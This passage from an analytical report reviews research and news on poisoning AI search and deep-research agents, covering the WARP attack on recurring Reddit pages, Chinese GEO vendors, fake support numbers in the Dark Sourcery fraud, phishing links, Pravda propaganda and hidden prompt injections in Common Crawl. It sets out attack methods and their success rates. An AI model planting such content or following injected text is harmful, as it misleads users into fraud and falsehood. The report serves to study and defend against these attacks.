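The experiments also differed in how long they ran before results were measured. Guerra and colleagues measured after 25 days, once the answers had become fairly stable from day to day. AI companies' crawlers had taken ten days to find the pages on the team's old domain, so a week may have been too short for a new site. Posts on popular platforms don't face the same delay, and Doubao cited one the day after it was published.

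Indexing probably matters most. The 15 Abu Dhabi pages that nobody submitted to Google also failed completely, despite having 25 days and almost no competition. Liu and colleagues don't mention submitting their WordPress site to a search engine. If they didn't, both studies show a new site staying invisible when nobody had submitted it. GitHub Pages sites also share a well-known parent domain, which may have helped the submitted pages, though it did nothing for the others. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Still, submitting a site takes little effort, so the WordPress failure is not very reassuring.

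### Editable pages that recur across questions

A deep-research agent runs many searches on one question and writes a cited report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often return the same few pages, and that anyone can add to some of them. Running many searches therefore may not dilute the influence of a single bad page.

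The Cornell researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved were user-generated content, mostly from Reddit. They measured a page's recurrence as the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

recurrence = questions that retrieve the page ÷ all questions on the topic

The same pages recur because an agent's searches on a topic differ mainly in wording. When someone asks how to cancel Xfinity, an American internet service, the agent runs several searches about the same problem on the same search engine, which ranks a few forum threads highly for nearly any wording. An attacker can therefore add a comment to one of those threads without knowing what the user will ask or what the agent will search for. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated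 page for two or more questions.

Pages recurred partly because most of the questions on a topic were rewordings of one another. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one group, all of which asked which of two vacuum cleaners is better. Recurrence was rare where official or medical sites dominate the results. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced at most one recurring user-generated page per agent.

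The attack, called WARP, appends a short promotion of a made-up product or business to a recurring page. The researchers tested it by intercepting search results on the way to the agent, without posting anything on the web. If the target page was among the results, their software added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract a search engine shows. In one run they added praise for a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin, and the agent's report recommended the restaurant and cited the Reddit thread.

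For the invented name to reach the user, the search has to return the altered page (exposure) and the agent then has to mention the name. No report mentioned a name without exposure, so:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

For Co-STORM, with one page altered per topic, this gives 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. The two factors correspond to PoisonedRAG's retrieval and generation conditions, except that here a real search engine determines whether the page is retrieved.

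The paper defines its headline range of 38–51% in two different ways. The abstract describes it as the share of reports that cite the planted text, while the introduction describes it as the share that mention the invented name after the search has returned the altered snippet. The detailed results match the introduction. Across all runs, whether or not the search returned the altered snippet, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the name, depending on the agent.

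Even those figures assume that the comment is already in the snippet. On the live web, it would first have to get past the forum's moderators and then be chosen by the search engine for an extract of about 25 words. Reddit, which supplied more than half of the user-generated pages, was one of the sites where Liu and colleagues found posting difficult. The snippet assumption matters less than it might, because in a second test the researchers added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic, and 18% to 31% of reports still mentioned the name.

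All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers avoided attacking commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false content, but they checked which sources two of them cite. User-generated content made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research, so the two products may differ greatly in how exposed they are to attack.

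### The supplement forum

Vendors were apparently already trying something similar. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum accused companies that sell peptides and hormone therapy of covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. The moderators banned standalone posts on both subjects and moved the discussion to weekly threads, as Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) describes. Nobody measured whether the posts changed any chatbot's answers.

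Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov say the ban followed publicity about their work. That order is doubtful, since 404 Media reported the ban before it covered their preprint in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

The case led the Cornell team to run Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, with mentions of a nonexistent compound planted in the search snippets. Searches returned the planted text for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of all reports mentioned the compound. This lower rate is probably more realistic than the earlier ones, because these questions varied much more than rewordings of a single query.

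### Defences, and the cost of blocking user content

The Cornell researchers tried to detect the planted text before it reached the agent. Filters that look for improbable wording did little better than chance. The planted text was more fluent than real forum posts, so a filter that discards odd writing would remove genuine users' posts and keep the advertisement. The researchers also calculated that having a language model screen every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls, or 7% to 11% if it screened only user-generated pages. They did not report how much planted text this screening would catch.

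Checking the finished report didn't work either. An attacked report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other, which is unsurprising when the attack changes only a sentence or two.

Blocking user-generated sites altogether stops the attack from working through them. The researchers blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The average report then drew on 10.2 pages instead of 12.5, and its quality score, assigned by another language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. This drop of 0.04 is very weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that blocking degrades the reports.

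The researchers reply that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and is barely affected by the loss of first-hand experience. That seems plausible. A report on cancelling Xfinity could score just as well without the forum threads where customers explain what worked for them, but be less useful to someone trying to cancel.

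## Manipulation observed in the wild, and the response to it

People who plant content for profit or politics don't publish their success rates, so the evidence in reports of real manipulation tends to be incomplete. There may be clear proof that someone planted content but no sign that an AI system repeated it, or proof that a system repeated it but no sign that this hurt anyone.

### The Apollo-9 wristband and the GEO trade

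Every 15 March, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) airs an evening programme that exposes companies for cheating consumers. In 2026 one of its targets was the sale of GEO services. At CCTV's request, someone from the industry used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce site, to promote a smart wristband that didn't exist. According to the China Media Project, the fictional wristband, called the Apollo-9, came with "quantum entanglement sensing" and glowing reviews from invented customers and experts.

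More than a dozen promotional articles went out through the system. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband when asked about smart wearable devices. This seems more impressive than the data-void experiment, where every question contained the invented term, because plenty of honest pages also answer general questions about wearables. But neither account says how many questions were asked or how many attempts failed, and the producers of a television demonstration have every reason to show the attempts that worked.

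ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. That is hard to reconcile with the Fudan researchers' test, in which Doubao took no more than an hour and a half to repeat content they had bought for $14. Alibaba said that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. That may be true, but it is irrelevant because planted articles reach a model through retrieval.

Chinese media call the practice "AI poisoning", a term the China Media Project says means embedding hidden instructions. The Apollo-9 articles, as described, contained false claims but no hidden instructions, so they were crafted content rather than prompt injection.

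The wristband was CCTV's test and harmed nobody, but the vendors were real businesses. Three-month subscriptions to GEO services cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. The founder of another firm told CCTV that the firm's customers poison AI answers while hoping that nobody else will.

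By August 2026, the trade had extended to company earnings announcements. A Caixin Global digest cites a GEO executive who says listed companies, their PR firms and vendors now meet before results come out to shape what AI systems will tell investors. Vendors work out what investors are likely to ask, check how AI products currently answer, and post material that promotes the client's version. Some clients want to bury bad coverage, and others to damage a competitor. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, and vendors promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the tailored version.

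That promise is a sales pitch, and it far exceeds what the experiments achieved on subjects with existing coverage. The prices and client numbers are decent evidence that companies pay for planted content, but not that it works, since a customer can't easily tell whether a favourable answer came from the vendor's posts or would have appeared anyway. Nobody has measured how many shoppers or investors the content misled.

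PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that a company could get AI Overviews to call it the best in its category just by publishing an article, even on its own website, that ranked it first.

### Fake support numbers and phishing pages

In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a fraud campaign known as Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the criminals post fake customer-service numbers for airlines, travel sites and banks, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews pass them on to people who want to cancel a flight or check a branch's opening hours. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to do what they ask but charges far more than the official price.

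Thousands of the posts appear each day on government and university websites and on social networks. Emojis and unusual characters in the phone numbers help the posts get past filters, but AI systems can still read the digits. Removing a post often has little effect because AI systems can keep using archived copies.

Globes describes the whole chain, from planted post to overcharged caller, but gives figures only for the first part. The researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands. Globes doesn't report for how many brands an AI product gave out a false phone number, how often AI products gave false answers, how many people were victims or how much money they lost.

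Google told the researchers that reports of misleading AI-generated information were out of scope for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary between queries. That is a weak reason to dismiss a fraud, since a phone number that appears in one answer in fifty will still reach many callers. The experiments on AI search handled the same variation by repeating queries and reporting a rate.

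Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports how often four AI assistants returned malicious links. In June 2026 Netcraft, a security company that tracks phishing, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers, in the words an ordinary customer might use. Of 2,905 responses, about 49 (1.7%) contained a malicious link. In one answer, Copilot's first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page, and a question about the official website of the department store Kohl's returned a link to a fake shop. Perplexity returned the most malicious links.

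A rate of 1.7% is low but worrying for a question as basic as where to log in to a bank. The brands were well known and had official websites, so there was no data void. In Netcraft's 2025 tests, the main problem was that models invented web addresses nobody had registered yet, whereas the 2026 links led to live sites that attackers controlled.

Netcraft doesn't establish that anyone wrote those pages for AI systems. It attributes the results to malicious GEO, but the evidence it cites is Germain's hot-dog page and a Fudan University study of attacks on AI search, neither of which concerns the phishing pages it found. A criminal could have built a fake bank page for email victims or ordinary search results, and the page could have appeared in an AI answer by chance. Netcraft also reports no victims.

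Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an earlier case in which the intent is clearer. An attacker created SolanaApis, a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain, in what Netcraft considers an effort to poison AI coding assistants.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that translate and republish huge quantities of pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. In October researchers in Manchester, Bern and London reported that chatbots did so far less often. Their study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, concluded that the real problem was a shortage of good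 sources. NewsGuard's figures below come from the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 false claims spread by the network, each put in an innocent, a leading and a malign style | 13 direct questions asking for a yes or no, an explanation and sources |
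| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Other results | 48.22% debunked it, 18.22% gave no answer | 8% cited a Pravda site |

Much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. A leading question assumes the false claim is true, and a malign one comes from a user who wants disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the claim was true. But wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If NewsGuard's innocent questions had also produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two styles would have needed to average about 48% to bring the overall rate to 33.55%.

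The claims tested also differed. Only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard. Three concerned broad claims that the press had debunked many times, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots, some of which may have been worse. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, a few weeks after NewsGuard's report, so AI companies had some time to fix the failures it had publicised.

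So both results can be right. NewsGuard measured how chatbots handled the network's claims when two thirds of the prompts pushed them towards a false answer, while Alyukov and colleagues measured how chatbots answered plain questions. Neither study sampled the questions people really ask, so neither rate is the share of users who encounter Russian disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full list of prompts and its scoring rules, and of counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's results have a separate category for debunking, so the last charge is hard to judge without the scoring rules.

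The average was 8%, but products differed widely. Copilot cited a Pravda site in 28 of its 104 responses (27%), Grok in six, and ChatGPT and Gemini in none. Gemini still gave most of the false answers. Of the 34 responses that cited the network, four used it to support a false claim. Most of the others cautioned the reader or linked the claim to disinformation, but a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one warned that the site itself was a source of disinformation.

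Alyukov and colleagues base their argument for data voids on which questions produced those 34 citations. They reason that if the network had successfully "groomed" chatbots, its sites should turn up across all kinds of questions. The three broad questions produced no citations, NewsGuard's narrow claims produced 14, and the obscure Pravda stories produced 20. The researchers add that Pravda republishes material whether or not other media cover it, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

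The pattern is convincing evidence about where planted content gets through, but much weaker evidence against manipulation, because a data void explains why a chatbot finds a page, not why someone published it. An operation that publishes on everything will fill data voids without needing to know where they are. The Abu Dhabi researchers planted all their pages deliberately, and those pages worked because nobody else had written on the subject. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they can't entirely rule out a campaign directed at data voids.

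The network's material can also reach AI answers indirectly, through Wikipedia, a more respected source. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites as sources. DFRLab also found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. None of this work measured whether any reader came to believe a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues warn that exaggerating the network's reach is itself harmful, because Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

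### Propaganda in training data

Much of the discussion of grooming is about models learning propaganda during training, which they can then repeat without looking anything up. An operator can block a bad website from retrieval in an afternoon, but removing what a model has learned may require expensive retraining.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly release.

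DFRLab then gave the opening of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, to see whether it would complete them from memory. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of Doppelgänger's sites.

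A text's presence in the archive therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned it. DFRLab couldn't run the test on Pravda itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is fair for the RT article but still a guess for Pravda.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

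Two studies in 2026 searched Common Crawl for prompt injections. In one, Google searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini separate real injections from other matches, such as articles about injections, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, requests for more helpful summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a few crude attempts to steal data or delete a user's files.

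Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but published no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding two sources that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table shows the injections' apparent purposes, with some counted under more than one.

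| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Many of the people who write these injections are website owners trying to repel AI crawlers, not criminals. Reputation manipulation, the category closest to crafting, makes up about a tenth of the total. It includes product promotion, demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to get a job candidate chosen. That share overstates how many people are involved, because 541 of the 542 injections that demand to be cited as a source follow one template on a single host.

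About 87% of the injections were invisible to people reading the pages. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The tests didn't use a complete AI search product, so they don't show how often a planted instruction reaches a real user.

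Both searches would miss injections in unfamiliar wording, in most social media posts, and on pages that show different text to AI agents than to ordinary crawlers. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, but that share is partly a result of searching for phrases that do so. The searches would miss far more of the content crafted for retrieval. A fake review of the Apollo-9 or a fraudulent airline phone number contains no instruction, so neither search could have found it.

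### Google's spam policy

Google changed the definition of spam that opens its spam policies, and the marketing company Birdeye dates the change to 15 May 2026. Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old version defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google Search into ranking content highly. The new version adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", but Google created no new categories of spam.

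Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect violations of its policy, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. The existing rule against mass-produced pages would cover the Apollo-9 articles, and the one against hidden text would cover many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. A single handwritten page like Germain's fits none of the specific rules well, though the broad definition could include it. The policy applies only to Google's own search, not to ChatGPT or Doubao.

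Google's policy includes no enforcement figures. A June 2026 headline on Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* page announced that a spam update had finished rolling out, but that doesn't show whether the update was related to AI answers. The Dark Sourcery researchers were still finding active attacks in September.

### The response in China

China had no rules specifically on GEO when the CCTV programme aired. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an analysis for advertising lawyers, argued soon afterwards that existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights could already be used against the worst practices. By August, the Caixin Global digest cited a law professor, Zhao Binghao, who considered the definition of GEO abuse, the liability and the penalties all unsettled. The two views are largely compatible. A firm that publishes fake reviews of its own product is plainly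 advertising falsely, but it is less clear what the GEO vendor, the site that hosts the reviews and the AI company each owe the customer.

Regulators also issued warnings after the broadcast, and the market regulator's advertising priorities for the year included AI-generated content. A research academy under the industry ministry had already held meetings on standards, where participants proposed credibility ratings for GEO services. GALA expects further action because a similar exposé of digital advertising a decade earlier led to a revised advertising law and several enforcement campaigns.

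Neither GALA nor the Caixin Global digest names a vendor that regulators have punished. GALA wrote too early to report much enforcement, so the omission is weak evidence that none has happened. Some AI companies have acted on their own. Tencent filters the sources for its Yuanbao chatbot, and Alibaba has an experimental fact-checking feature in Qwen.

The official campaign also has a political side. The China Media Project notes that officials discuss AI poisoning together with "value infiltration", a phrase they associate with hostile Western forces. Rules against fake wristband reviews could therefore also keep unwelcome political material out of chatbots' answers.

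### Whether ATLAS should call crafting Realized

For MITRE to move retrieval content crafting from Demonstrated to Realized, a threat actor must have used it in a real-world incident. The Apollo-9 case doesn't qualify because CCTV commissioned it. The vendors' ordinary work is real, but it ranges from honest marketing to fraud, and no published case traces a client's false claim through an AI answer to a customer. Netcraft's findings involve real criminals and real AI answers, but no evidence that the criminals wrote their pages for AI systems. Whether Pravda intended to influence chatbots is still disputed.

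Dark Sourcery does meet the scale's requirement, which is only that someone has used the technique, so the missing victim count doesn't matter. According to the researchers, criminals wrote posts for AI systems to retrieve, the systems gave out the phone numbers in them, and callers overpaid. The campaign also fits the definition if "the victim's database" includes the web pages that an AI product searches. The July 2026 ATLAS release still has the Demonstrated label, but it came out two months before Globes reported the campaign. Ideally, MITRE would have one fully documented case to support changing the label, with the planted post, the AI answer that repeated it and a record of what the caller paid.
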